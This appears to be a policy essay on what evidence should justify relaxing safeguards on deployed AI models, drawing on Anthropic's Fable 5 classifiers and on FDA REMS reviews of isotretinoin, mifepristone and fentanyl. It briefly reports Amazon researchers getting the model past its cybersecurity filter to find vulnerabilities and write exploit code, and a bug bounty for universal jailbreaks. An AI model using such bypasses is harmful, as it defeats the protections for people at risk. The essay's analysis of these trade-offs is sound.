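# What evidence should justify relaxing a safeguard on a deployed AI system

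## What safeguards are, and why loosening one is a separate decision

A safeguard on an AI system is a restriction on what the system does or whom it serves. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or check a user's age before discussing certain subjects. Companies put safeguards in place when they release a model, and they often relax some of them while people are using the system, by removing, narrowing or weakening them.

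Suppose a company's model refuses most questions about biology, and the company wants it to answer more of them. The company must first decide what it needs to know. It can use complaints to estimate roughly how many harmless questions went unanswered, but not how many dangerous requests the restriction stopped, or whether the people making those requests would have made progress without it. AI companies have usually settled such questions without a published standard of evidence. Drug regulators have a legal procedure for a similar decision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a safety programme for a risky medicine, and a statute governs how the agency reviews, changes and ends that programme.

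### The kinds of safeguard in use in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined several kinds of safeguard when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One kind is training the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Changing a trained refusal usually means training the model further.

A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as risky. The company can retrain or replace it without changing the main model. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities on a large scale to train a competing model). When one flags a request or answer, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and a notice of the switch. This switch, called a fallback, is milder than a refusal. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions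 involved no fallback.

A company can also set different restrictions for different users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For selected biology researchers, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Age checks work on the same principle. Another safeguard is human approval, where an AI agent prepares an action, such as a payment or a change to a live database, and waits for a person to agree to it.

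These measures work in layers. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single layer gives perfect protection, but together they make the model very hard to misuse. This makes it harder to decide later whether to loosen one layer, because a good safety record reflects all of them together and doesn't show how much of the protection came from the one the company wants to loosen.

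Safeguards also differ in whether users can see them. Fable 5 launched with a restriction on frontier language model development that took effect without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that it would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The company then made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Visibility affects what evidence can be collected, because users who don't know a safeguard acted on their request can't report that it acted wrongly.

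### Two kinds of error

Every kind of safeguard can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses but answer an attacker who presents the same question as fiction. An access list may exclude an honest researcher at an obscure laboratory and admit someone with a stolen account. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will probably delay some good ones and approve a bad one.

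Fable 5's classifiers produced a false positive and, arguably, a false negative. In launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Amazon researchers also found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until the controls were lifted at the end of the month. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as routine defensive work that its filter blocked only out of caution. Calling this a false negative therefore depends on a prior judgement about which requests are harmful, and on that the company and the government appeared to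 disagree.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When a filter has an adjustable threshold, catching more harmful requests typically means flagging more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

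Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and blocks 1% of the harmless requests while missing 5% of the harmful ones. It stops 95 harmful requests, lets 5 through, and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of what it blocks is harmless, even though the classifier is fairly accurate. If the company relaxes the threshold in a way that halves the false positives and doubles the false negatives, about 5,000 more harmless requests are answered and 5 more harmful ones succeed. The change is worth making only if the average harmful answer does less than about a thousand times as much damage as the average harmless answer does good. That may well be true for a request that exposes a minor bug, but it is plainly false for help with a biological weapon.

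A better classifier can avoid the trade-off by sorting requests more accurately, which is how Anthropic described its August 2026 loosening of Fable 5's biology filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But false positives can also fall because the company changes what it permits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a new permission that lets users find vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop exploits for them. Better sorting calls for tests of the classifier, while a new permission calls for evidence about what people will do with the newly allowed answers. A single percentage may not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

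### How loosening differs from first release

Before a release, a company can still hold the model back. Anthropic judged that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. After a release, the company is choosing between two versions of a product that people already depend on. Some depend on its answers, while others depend on the restriction, such as a school that chose a product because of its age check. A change made centrally can reach all of them at once.

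By then the company also has a record of what the safeguard blocked, which users complained and which attempts to get around it worked. On launch day it has only its own tests and those of outside partners. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep all traffic on them for 30 days, partly to investigate new attacks and partly to find false positives. The record can still have gaps, because Anthropic let eligible customers use the later Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until a new storage system was ready.

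The misuse record comes from a period when the safeguard was on. If a company sees almost no misuse, the safeguard may be working well, or few people may be trying. Some would-be attackers never send a request because they expect a refusal, so they leave no trace in the logs. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak (a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour) and found none. That is good evidence that the safeguard was hard to break, but hardly any evidence of how many people would misuse the system without it, or how much damage they would do.

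### What each mistake costs

A company that drops a needed safeguard may help someone do great harm, and restoring the safeguard later would not take back dangerous answers the model had already given. Anthropic says its assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but a malicious actor could also use it to design dangerous viruses.

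Keeping a needless safeguard also does harm, which is easier to overlook because it rarely takes the form of an incident. Under Fable 5's first biology filter, people lost the best model's help with reading laboratory results, understanding symptoms and studying for a course, and clinicians lost some of its help with their patients. The low overall rate of fallbacks understates this harm because the fallbacks were concentrated in particular groups. Biologists met them on most professional questions, while a lawyer might never have met one. Research on treatments often looks like research on poisons. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and a cautious filter would have trouble distinguishing such work from an attempt to make a poison. If the filter delays a treatment, the harm to patients who go without it counts just as harm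 to the victims of an attack does.

Users can also take a blocked request to another model. When Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Blocking such a task on Fable 5 prevents little harm, and may even push people towards a system with weaker safeguards and less monitoring, where the original company can no longer see what they do. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities that only the restricted model has, so its strength depends on what rival systems can do, which changes every few months.

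### The FDA's safety programmes for risky drugs

American drug law addresses both concerns in one statute. FDA approval means that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for its intended use. For most drugs, the agency then relies on routine measures such as the label and studies after approval, but for a minority it also requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Congress created REMS in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) traces the first such programmes to the 1980s and reports that 16 drugs had restrictive ones before the law passed. Until then, the FDA could recommend a programme of this general type. The 2007 law gave it explicit power to require one, along with ways to follow up and enforce the requirement.

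A REMS can be light or heavy. At the light end, the manufacturer gives each patient a leaflet or writes to doctors about a risk. At the heavy end are the elements to assure safe use, which restrict who may prescribe, supply or receive the drug. The FDA, in *What's in a REMS?*, gives examples of each:

- special training or certification for prescribers
- certification for pharmacies and other suppliers
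- supply only in certain settings, such as hospitals with staff and equipment for a particular emergency
- proof of a safe condition before supply, such as a negative pregnancy test
- monitoring during or after treatment, such as periodic eye tests
- enrolment of patients in a registry

Several of these have rough counterparts in AI. Certification resembles vetted access to Mythos 5, and requiring a test result before each supply resembles running a classifier on each request.

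The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section allows the agency to impose these elements only on a drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw. The elements must be proportionate to a specific serious risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug. Within 30 days of imposing an element, the agency must explain publicly how the element will reduce the risk. A manufacturer may later propose dropping an element if it gives an "adequate rationale".

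Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne that can cause life-threatening birth defects, is an example of a heavy programme. The first safeguards were warnings and voluntary measures, but data presented in 2000 showed that 36% of women of childbearing age had started treatment without a pregnancy test. The present programme, iPLEDGE, makes the test a condition of getting the drug. Under the rules in an FDA briefing of March 2023, a patient who can become pregnant must see a certified prescriber and take two pregnancy tests at least 19 days apart. The patient must then collect the capsules within seven days of giving the sample for the second test, from a certified pharmacy that must first get authorisation from the programme's central system. Testing continues every month during treatment and for a month after it ends. More than 300,000 new patients enrol each year.

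### Why the comparison is useful

The FDA has a public, written procedure for removing safeguards and has used it many times. Its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* covers more than 300 programmes and over 700 modifications since 2008. RAPS (2024), a news service for regulatory professionals, reported that 67 of 312 programmes were still active. The 245 that ended include programmes that consisted of little more than a patient leaflet, which the agency decided in 2011 need not be part of a REMS, so the agency lifted fewer sets of restrictions than that number suggests. The remaining programmes are mostly strict. Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato (2025), in *REMS Logic Model*, counted 73 active in January 2025, of which 69 had elements to assure safe use. They also acknowledge concerns about whether the programmes work and about the quality of the data that manufacturers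 submit, so the FDA's record is more useful as a set of example decisions than as a standard for evidence.

One of those decisions concerned isotretinoin's waiting period. A patient who missed the first seven-day window had to wait 19 days before another pregnancy test. According to the FDA briefing, 15 to 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the window and had their treatment delayed. Since the programme's twelfth year, the wait had also revealed 12 pregnancies before any exposure to the drug. The agency took advice from outside experts at a public meeting and in November 2023 told manufacturers to replace the wait with an immediate repeat test in a medical setting, according to its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* page. The FDA approved the formal change in February 2026 and later moved the planned start from August to November 15 to allow more testing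 of the computer system, according to its notice *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026). An immediate test could miss a pregnancy too early to detect. Because the FDA published its figures before it decided, a critic could use them to argue that the 12 cases justified keeping the wait.

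## Who may ask for a change, and who must prove what

Whether 12 pregnancies justified keeping isotretinoin's 19-day wait depends partly on who had the burden of proof. If a safeguard stays until someone shows that it does nothing useful, the 12 pregnancies were probably enough to justify keeping the wait. If the FDA had to show that the wait was worth the delays it caused, they may not have been enough. The REMS statute (21 U.S.C. § 355-1) specifies who may propose changing such a safeguard and how fast the FDA must respond, but it is much less clear about how strong the evidence has to be.

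### The tests for imposing a REMS

Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may require a REMS only if it finds the programme necessary for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. The agency must consider six factors:

- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their condition is
- how much the drug should help them
- how long treatment lasts
- how serious the known or possible harms are, and how often such harms occur in these patients anyway
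- whether the drug is a new molecular entity, meaning roughly that its active ingredient is new to medicine

The FDA can also add a REMS to a drug already on sale, but only after it learns of new safety information. That term covers trial results, reports of harm, and evidence about how well an existing REMS is working.

The elements to assure safe use must also be proportionate and not unduly burdensome. In judging the burden, the FDA must particularly consider people with life-threatening conditions, people with functional limitations and people who have trouble reaching health care, such as those in rural areas. As far as practicable, the elements must also match those for other drugs with similar risks and fit the way pharmacies and hospitals already handle medicines. If the FDA first approved the drug without such elements, it must find that lighter measures, such as a patient leaflet,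 would not control the risk before adding them.

These tests all apply to imposing a restriction. Congress set no separate tests for keeping one, and courts have since had to decide whether the FDA must apply the same tests again when it reviews an old programme.

### Who can start a change

The manufacturer may propose adding, changing or removing any part of a REMS at any time, as long as it gives an adequate rationale. The FDA may also, at any time, order the manufacturer to submit a change, normally within 120 days. It may do so only to keep the drug's benefits above its risks, to reduce the burden on the health care system, or to accommodate a generic version that runs a comparable programme of its own. Because reducing the burden is a sufficient ground, the FDA can simplify a programme without first finding that the drug has become safer. For example, it ordered isotretinoin's manufacturers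 to replace the 19-day wait.

Doctors and patients have no such right, although they bear most of the burden. They can write to the agency, petition it or sue. In October 2022 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and 48 other organisations petitioned the FDA to end the REMS for the abortion drug mifepristone, mainly so that doctors could use it more easily to treat miscarriage. The FDA refused, replying that miscarriage was not an approved use and that only the company holding the drug's approval could ask to add one. Patients also can't count on the manufacturer to argue for them, since a restriction can be commercially useful. Congress barred manufacturers from using these elements to block or delay a competitor's generic. Users of AI systems are in a similar position. A biologist whose requests keep being blocked by a filter can complain, but the developer decides whether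 to reconsider it.

When a manufacturer and the FDA disagree about an element of a drug's risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), the manufacturer can take the dispute to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of federal scientists and clinicians. Nobody who reviewed the drug may sit on the board for that dispute. The board hears both sides and publishes a recommendation, and the FDA then decides. The manufacturer cannot use this route to contest whether the drug needs a REMS at all.

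### Three classes of change

In its June 2020 guidance on REMS modifications, the FDA sorts changes by how much they affect the safety information, the safe use of the drug and what people have to do.

| Class | Effect | Examples | Adequate rationale | When the change can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Editorial only | A new company address, a corrected spelling | Not needed | When the FDA receives it |
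| Minor modification | Limited | Online enrolment alongside paper, new call-centre hours | Needed | 30 days after the FDA receives it; the FDA must act within 60 |
| Major modification | Substantial | Removing an element, changing how often patients take a laboratory test, ending the whole programme | Needed | Only after approval; the FDA must act within 180 days |

For every class of change, the manufacturer sends a detailed description, with clean and marked-up copies of the programme's documents. The FDA also recommends including a history of every change since the programme began. The FDA checks the manufacturer's classification and objects within 14 days if it is wrong, so a manufacturer can't gain time by calling a major change minor. A minor change that the manufacturer starts after 30 days remains provisional until the FDA approves it. If a manufacturer bundles several changes, the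 longest deadline applies to all of them.

Removing an element or ending the programme is always a major modification. Even deleting the line on an enrolment form where a prescriber confirms they understand the risk counts as major. Adding an element is also major, because the FDA classifies changes by size, whether they tighten or loosen the programme. A manufacturer that wants to tighten its programme may therefore also wait up to 180 days. That would be a poor rule for an AI developer that has just found a flaw in a filter and needs to fix it the same day.

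If the FDA misses its deadline, the existing programme stays in force. A manufacturer therefore never wins a relaxation by default.

### What "adequate rationale" leaves open

Until 2012, a manufacturer that wanted to change its programme had to submit a full REMS assessment, the report on whether each part of the programme is working. Congress then replaced that requirement with the adequate rationale but did not define the term. According to the FDA's guidance, a rationale "may include" the reasons for the change, its likely effect on the risk, on patients' access and on the health care system, and "other appropriate evidence or data". A manufacturer can instead cite an assessment from the previous 18 months if its data support the change. If the FDA ordered the change, the manufacturer needs no rationale.

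The guidance is not binding and does not rule out a rationale that consists mostly of argument. It sets no minimum number of patients, length of follow-up or degree of statistical certainty. Most importantly, it gives no figure for how much extra harm would be acceptable in return for easier access.

Suppose a serious complication affects 1 in 1,000 patients while a restriction is in force, and a study of 10,000 patients treated without the restriction finds 13 cases where 10 would be expected. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 per 1,000. A manufacturer could correctly report that the study found no statistically significant increase in harm, and a critic could correctly reply that it does not rule out a doubling. They disagree about how large an increase would matter, and reading the data more carefully won't settle that. Before a drug trial, statisticians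 deal with this by fixing a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm that would still be acceptable. This study would fail with a margin of 50% but pass with a margin of 150%.

The FDA has a reasonable case for leaving the term loose and setting no general threshold, because REMS programmes deal with risks as different as birth defects, infections and overdoses, and a single number could not suit them all. Those differences would not prevent the agency from asking each manufacturer to propose a margin for its own drug before anyone has seen the results.

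### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

When the FDA first considers a REMS, the burden is on the agency to find the programme necessary. (The manufacturer still has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so it may accept a REMS it dislikes in order to get approval.) Once the programme exists, the burden falls on whoever wants to remove an element. A manufacturer must give a rationale that convinces the FDA, while the FDA, if it acts on its own initiative, must find that one of its statutory grounds applies. Otherwise, the element stays.

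In court, the person challenging an FDA decision carries the burden of proof, whichever way the agency decided. Judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, they check whether the agency considered what the law required and gave a rational explanation. They do not decide for themselves whether the drug needs the restriction.

The existing safeguard therefore usually stays in place when the evidence is unclear. This results from the order of the steps, though, and Congress never wrote that a REMS remains justified until someone disproves it. An AI company usually has no separate steps, because the same organisation proposes the change, judges the rationale and decides how long to take. Unless it states beforehand whether the safeguard stays if the evidence is unclear, the people who most want the change may decide that during the process.

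### Two rules for doubtful cases

One possible rule is that a safeguard stays until someone shows that it is unnecessary. The main argument for it is that, as with AI misuse records, a good safety record built up under a safeguard is weak evidence of what would happen without it. A later reviewer may also underrate the specific danger that prompted the restriction, having never seen it because the restriction worked. The party asking for removal often profits from wider use and often holds the best data, so it is fair to make it produce the evidence. Harm to a patient may be permanent, while a needless restriction can be lifted later. An agency would also have little time for other work if it had to justify every restriction again whenever a new paper appeared.

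The opposite rule is that whoever imposes a safeguard must keep showing that it is needed. Its supporters point out that a restriction burdens people who have mostly done nothing wrong, and that the FDA may impose one only when necessary. A restriction that was necessary in a drug's first year, when nobody knew much about the drug, may not be necessary after millions of people have taken it. The burdens also add up every day and usually go unreported. And if a restriction applies to everyone, its critics may have no way to collect evidence against it. The FDA can order studies, suspend an element of the restriction or compare regions, but a rural doctor can do none of these.

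However, supporters of the second rule face a similar problem. A safeguard that works perfectly leaves no victims to point to, so its defenders can't easily prove that it is needed either. When a restriction applies everywhere, as with a filter that covers all users of an AI model, neither side can compare outcomes with and without it, so whichever side carries the burden of proof will tend to lose.

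One way to assign the burden of proof is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Let H be the harm from dropping a safeguard that was needed, B the burden of keeping one that was not, and p the probability that the safeguard is needed. The expected harm of dropping it is p × H, and the expected burden of keeping it is (1 − p) × B, so dropping it is better when p is below B / (B + H). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and neither side should bear a heavier burden of proof. If wrongful removal is 19 times worse, the safeguard should be dropped only when the chance that it is needed is below 5%. This favours a heavy burden of proof on those who want to loosen a filter against biological weapons. For a filter that blocks questions about minor software bugs, it favours a light one, or even shifting the burden to those who want to keep the filter. The calculation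 leaves out the option of gathering better evidence before deciding, which is often the best choice if somebody can actually gather it.

### Mifepristone before the pandemic

Mifepristone, which patients take with misoprostol to end an early pregnancy, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) recounts its regulatory history. When the FDA approved the drug in 2000, it imposed three restrictions. Prescribers had to certify that they could date a pregnancy, diagnose an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) and provide or arrange surgery if something went wrong. Patients had to sign an agreement form. They also had to receive the drug in person at a clinic, medical office or hospital, from a certified prescriber or someone supervised by one. The 2007 law automatically converted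 these restrictions into a REMS.

In 2016 the FDA's scientific reviewers recommended dropping the patient form. They cited 15 years of experience showing that serious problems were rare and had not become more common. They also noted that clinics already counselled patients and documented their consent, and that the other two restrictions would remain. The commissioner kept the form, concluding that it would not interfere with access and would give "additional assurance" that patients understood the risks. Almost any safeguard could pass that test, because an extra check nearly always adds some assurance.

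### The pandemic suspension and the 2021 review

In July 2020 a federal court in Maryland barred the FDA from enforcing the in-person rule. The order lasted about six months. In April 2021 the FDA stopped enforcing the rule for the duration of the COVID-19 emergency. People were now using the drug without that restriction but with the other two still in place. This allowed an unplanned comparison that is normally impossible when a restriction applies to everyone. The FDA later observed that adverse events did not appear to have increased.

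This evidence was useful but not conclusive. The pandemic changed how people sought medical care in many other ways, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Each major complication of mifepristone also affects far fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, so a modest rise is hard to detect.

The FDA began a full review in May 2021, as part of its response to the Hawaii lawsuit. Its staff searched five years of medical literature and examined reports of adverse events, data from the pandemic and the programme's latest assessment. In December 2021 the agency decided to drop in-person dispensing, keep the prescriber certification and the patient form, and add a certification for pharmacies. It formally approved the change on January 3, 2023. Patients could then get a prescription by telehealth and receive the drug by post.

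The agency kept prescriber certification mainly because it had found no studies comparing prescribers who had the required qualifications with prescribers who did not. This is a strict application of the rule that a safeguard stays until someone shows it is unnecessary. In October 2025 Judge Jill Otake of the Hawaii court found the reasoning unacceptable, because every American prescriber had always needed the qualifications and so there was no unqualified group to study. Demanding such a study, she wrote, would make the restriction "self-perpetuating". The study would also have tested the wrong thing, because the restriction requires doctors to sign a form about their qualifications, and most of them might have the qualifications without it.

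She also objected to how the FDA had chosen its evidence. The agency limited itself to "objective safety data" and set aside most surveys and interviews, even those about the restrictions themselves. Yet the law requires it to consider burdens on patients and clinics, which rarely show up in data on complications. It did accept surveys on the number of prescribers, and used one to argue that many new prescribers might join and that the patient form would make sure they informed their patients. But it did not discuss the same survey's finding that 9% of the clinicians who had declined to offer medication abortion blamed the certification requirement.

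A comparison did exist in Canada, which had removed similar restrictions. Researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that medication abortion then became much more common there while complications remained stable. The study came out on December 8, 2021, eight days before the FDA issued its decision but more than four months after the agency closed its literature search. The government argued that without a cut-off date the FDA would never finish its review. Otake gave this argument some weight, but FDA staff had written notes on other late studies, including one published on the day of the final decision in 2023. The Canadian result may not fully apply to American health care, but it was much closer to the missing comparison than anything the FDA relied on.

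Otake also ruled that the FDA must reconsider the six factors for imposing a REMS when it reviews one. The government had argued that the factors concern only a drug's initial approval, and that the agency was not starting from "a blank slate". She disagreed, because Congress used the same words about benefits and risks for imposing a programme and for modifying one. On her reading, the FDA cannot presume that an old restriction is still justified, and must explain its conclusion.

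Otake required better reasons from the FDA, which the agency may yet supply, but she did not rule that the restrictions were unnecessary. The plaintiffs won their argument but had not asked her to strike the restrictions down, so she left them in place and sent the matter back to the agency. In January 2026, the court declined to retain jurisdiction in the meantime (*Order Declining to Retain Jurisdiction Pending Remand*, 2026).

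### Challenges from both directions

Judge Robert Ballou reached a similar result in Virginia in July 2026. His *Order* (2026) declared the 2023 programme arbitrary and capricious, though he ruled for the government on another of the plaintiffs' claims and planned to settle the constitutional ones before sending the matter back. Like Otake, he held that the FDA must consider three sets of statutory factors, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Virginia district court rules FDA unlawfully restricted abortion pill access*. He also compared mifepristone with drugs that have no REMS. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA's Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* quotes his figures of 0.65 deaths per 100,000 medication abortions and 2 per 100,000 patients given penicillin. He added that the FDA had approved mifepristone for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone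 disorder, at a higher dose and for longer use without a REMS. These comparisons make the restrictions look inconsistent, but they can't show what the death rate would be if the restrictions were lifted, since the mifepristone figure comes from patients who were covered by a REMS or its predecessor. In support of the FDA, government lawyer Noah Katzen's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) pointed the Hawaii court to the final outcome of a parallel case in Washington State.

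Louisiana sued for the opposite reason, arguing that the FDA had loosened its rules too much. On May 1, 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, temporarily sided with the state in an opinion by Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026). The panel repeated a criticism from one of the court's earlier decisions, that the FDA had relied on studies of remote prescribing while admitting that they "did not affirmatively support its position", as quoted in Must Read Alaska's *Federal Court Reinstates In-Person Requirement for Abortion Drug*. On this view, the agency needs positive evidence that removing a safeguard is safe, not just a lack of evidence of harm. Duncan also weighed the manufacturer's possible financial losses against Louisiana's interest in its own laws and the public's interest in avoiding unsafe procedures, as The Washington Times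 (2026) reported, and he acknowledged that the ruling would probably affect the whole country. The Supreme Court blocked the ruling while the case continued.

Judges thus criticized the FDA's decision both for keeping one restriction because studies were missing (in Hawaii) and for removing another based on weak studies (in the Fifth Circuit). The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because all the judges applied the same legal standard, under which an agency may decide on incomplete evidence but must explain why the gap should count for one side. They disagreed more about the evidence itself. In a July brief to the Fifth Circuit, 322 Reproductive Health Researchers (2026) called the scientific support for ending in-person dispensing "more than ample".

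Access to the courts is also uneven. A doctor who has to sign a form is directly subject to the restriction and can usually sue over it. Someone who fears that a relaxation will harm others has to show a personal injury, which is much harder. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to earlier relaxations of the restrictions on mifepristone because the doctors who brought it neither prescribed nor used the drug. In September 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel questioned Louisiana's right to sue, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*. Doubt tends to preserve a safeguard inside the FDA, but people who want it loosened can get a court hearing more easily than people who want it kept.

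### The position in late 2026

The 2023 rules were still in force in late 2026. They allowed remote prescribing and kept the three certification and consent requirements. The FDA was reviewing mifepristone's safety again. In July the agency and the manufacturers asked the Fifth Circuit not to require in-person dispensing again, partly because doing so would disrupt the review, according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. On August 31 a federal judge paused a suit by Texas and Florida until the FDA finishes, as Common Dreams' *Court Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue* (2026) reported. The agency has told a Louisiana court that it expects to finish by March 2027, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*. It has no statutory deadline, because the 180-day limit starts only when a manufacturer submits a proposed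 change.

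## What a periodic review of a safeguard measures

Drug manufacturers, unlike the FDA in its mifepristone review, have deadlines. Under the U.S. Code, the maker of a brand-name drug with a REMS must assess the programme within 18 months of the programme's approval, within three years, and in the seventh year. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA often wants a report every six months or every year. Makers of generics have no timetable, but the agency can order an assessment from them. A manufacturer must generally also submit an assessment when it seeks approval for a new use of the drug, and whenever the FDA needs one to decide whether to change the programme.

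In each assessment, the manufacturer must judge how far the programme, including each of its elements, is meeting each of its goals, or whether the goals or elements should change. Congress did not specify how to make that judgement.

After three years, the FDA may end the timetable for a manufacturer's reports on a drug's restrictions if it finds that the drug's serious risks are well enough understood and adequately controlled. The agency can keep the restrictions after the reports stop, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). Doctors and patients then still bear the burden of the restrictions, with no scheduled date for reviewing whether they are still worthwhile.

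A manufacturer no longer needs a full assessment to propose relaxing a restriction, but the assessments still matter because they are often the only regular record of what a restriction does.

### What goes into an assessment

The measures in FDA's *REMS Assessment* (2019), a draft guidance for manufacturers, fall into five groups:

- outreach, such as how many letters the manufacturer sent to doctors and how many doctors opened them
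- operation, such as how many pharmacies have certification and how many shipments went to places without it
- knowledge, usually from surveys of prescribers, pharmacists and patients
- safe use, such as how often patients had a required laboratory test before they got the drug
- health outcomes, such as the rate of serious bleeding, or a substitute such as the number of pregnancies exposed to a drug that causes birth defects

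The manufacturer should also measure the programme's burden on staff and its effect on patients' access to the drug. The FDA defines burden as the effort that staff spend on the programme beyond what good care would require. The manufacturer can measure this by, for example, timing pharmacists and nurses at each step. To assess access, it can look for regions without a certified clinic, or for a fall in prescriptions after a restriction begins. If prescriptions fall, the manufacturer has to find out whether the programme is keeping the drug from people who should not take it or from people who would benefit. An AI developer that sees fewer biology questions after adding a filter faces the same question.

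Every source of data has weaknesses. A survey can establish what doctors know, but not what they do. Voluntary reports of adverse events miss many cases, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. If a programme requires prescribers to report harm, reports may rise even while harm falls. When the programme ends, reports may drop simply because prescribers no longer have to file them. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers not to rely on any single measure. It also encourages them to submit their study protocols at least 90 days in advance, so that it can comment before they collect the data.

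Manufacturers should also set targets beforehand. The FDA illustrates this with a fictional heart medicine, Drug X, which causes a sudden neurological reaction in up to 10% of patients within half an hour of an infusion. Prompt treatment with a steroid works, but a delay may cause lasting damage. The programme aims to reduce that lasting damage. Its targets include training 100% of prescribers, a score of 80% on knowledge surveys, and a completed observation form for every patient. The FDA asks for a target on the health outcome where feasible, but its model plan has no target for how many patients end up with lasting damage, so the makers of Drug X could meet every target without learning whether they had met the goal.

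Under the guidance, a manufacturer that uses an assessment report to recommend changing or ending its REMS should include either an analysis of the expected effect on safe use or a plan to measure that effect. The second option is much weaker because it lets the manufacturer wait until after the change to look for harm.

### The logic model

The FDA's draft guidance of May 2024 proposes a "logic model" to connect a programme's activities to its results. The manufacturer starts with the risk and the gap in ordinary care that allows it to cause harm, then sets a goal. The rest of the model runs from inputs (staff, materials and strategies) to activities (such as training doctors), outputs (such as the number of doctors trained), outcomes (changes in what people know or do) and finally impact (the change in the harm itself).

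Training may not improve knowledge, better knowledge may not change prescribing, and different prescribing may not reduce injuries. The manufacturer and the FDA should agree in advance on a key performance indicator, which has the same role as the main endpoint in a clinical trial. Without one, a manufacturer with dozens of measures could emphasise whichever came out best.

The indicator usually tracks an outcome, such as how many patients had the test, because the harm itself is often too rare or too slow to measure. The indicator and the harm can therefore point in different directions:

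| | Harm looks acceptable | Harm looks worrying |
|---|---|---|
| **Target met** | The programme may be working, or something else may be keeping harm low | People are complying, but the design may be wrong or the data on harm may be poor |
| **Target missed** | The programme may be unnecessary, or the target may measure the wrong thing | The programme needs a review, and so may the drug's balance of benefit and risk |

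Both cases in the left-hand column can lead to the end of a programme. If the target was met, the manufacturer would need evidence that ordinary care now controls the risk, or that doctors would continue the precautions unprompted. If the target was missed, the low level of harm is only weak evidence that the programme isn't needed, because a badly chosen target could produce the same result.

The FDA still lists both the assessment guidance and the logic model guidance as drafts, and neither binds manufacturers.

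### A programme for fast-acting fentanyl

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) drugs are opioids that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. They are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who are already "opioid-tolerant" from regular use of other opioids. In people without that tolerance, they can slow breathing to a life-threatening degree. In 2011 the agency approved a REMS for these drugs, partly to ensure that they went only to appropriate patients, who had to be opioid-tolerant among other requirements.

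The programme relied heavily on training. Prescribers and pharmacies had to take a course and enrol every two years, only certified pharmacies could supply the drugs, and patients signed a form about the risks. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (HHS OIG, 2020) examines the manufacturers' reports up to 2017 and the FDA's reviews of them.

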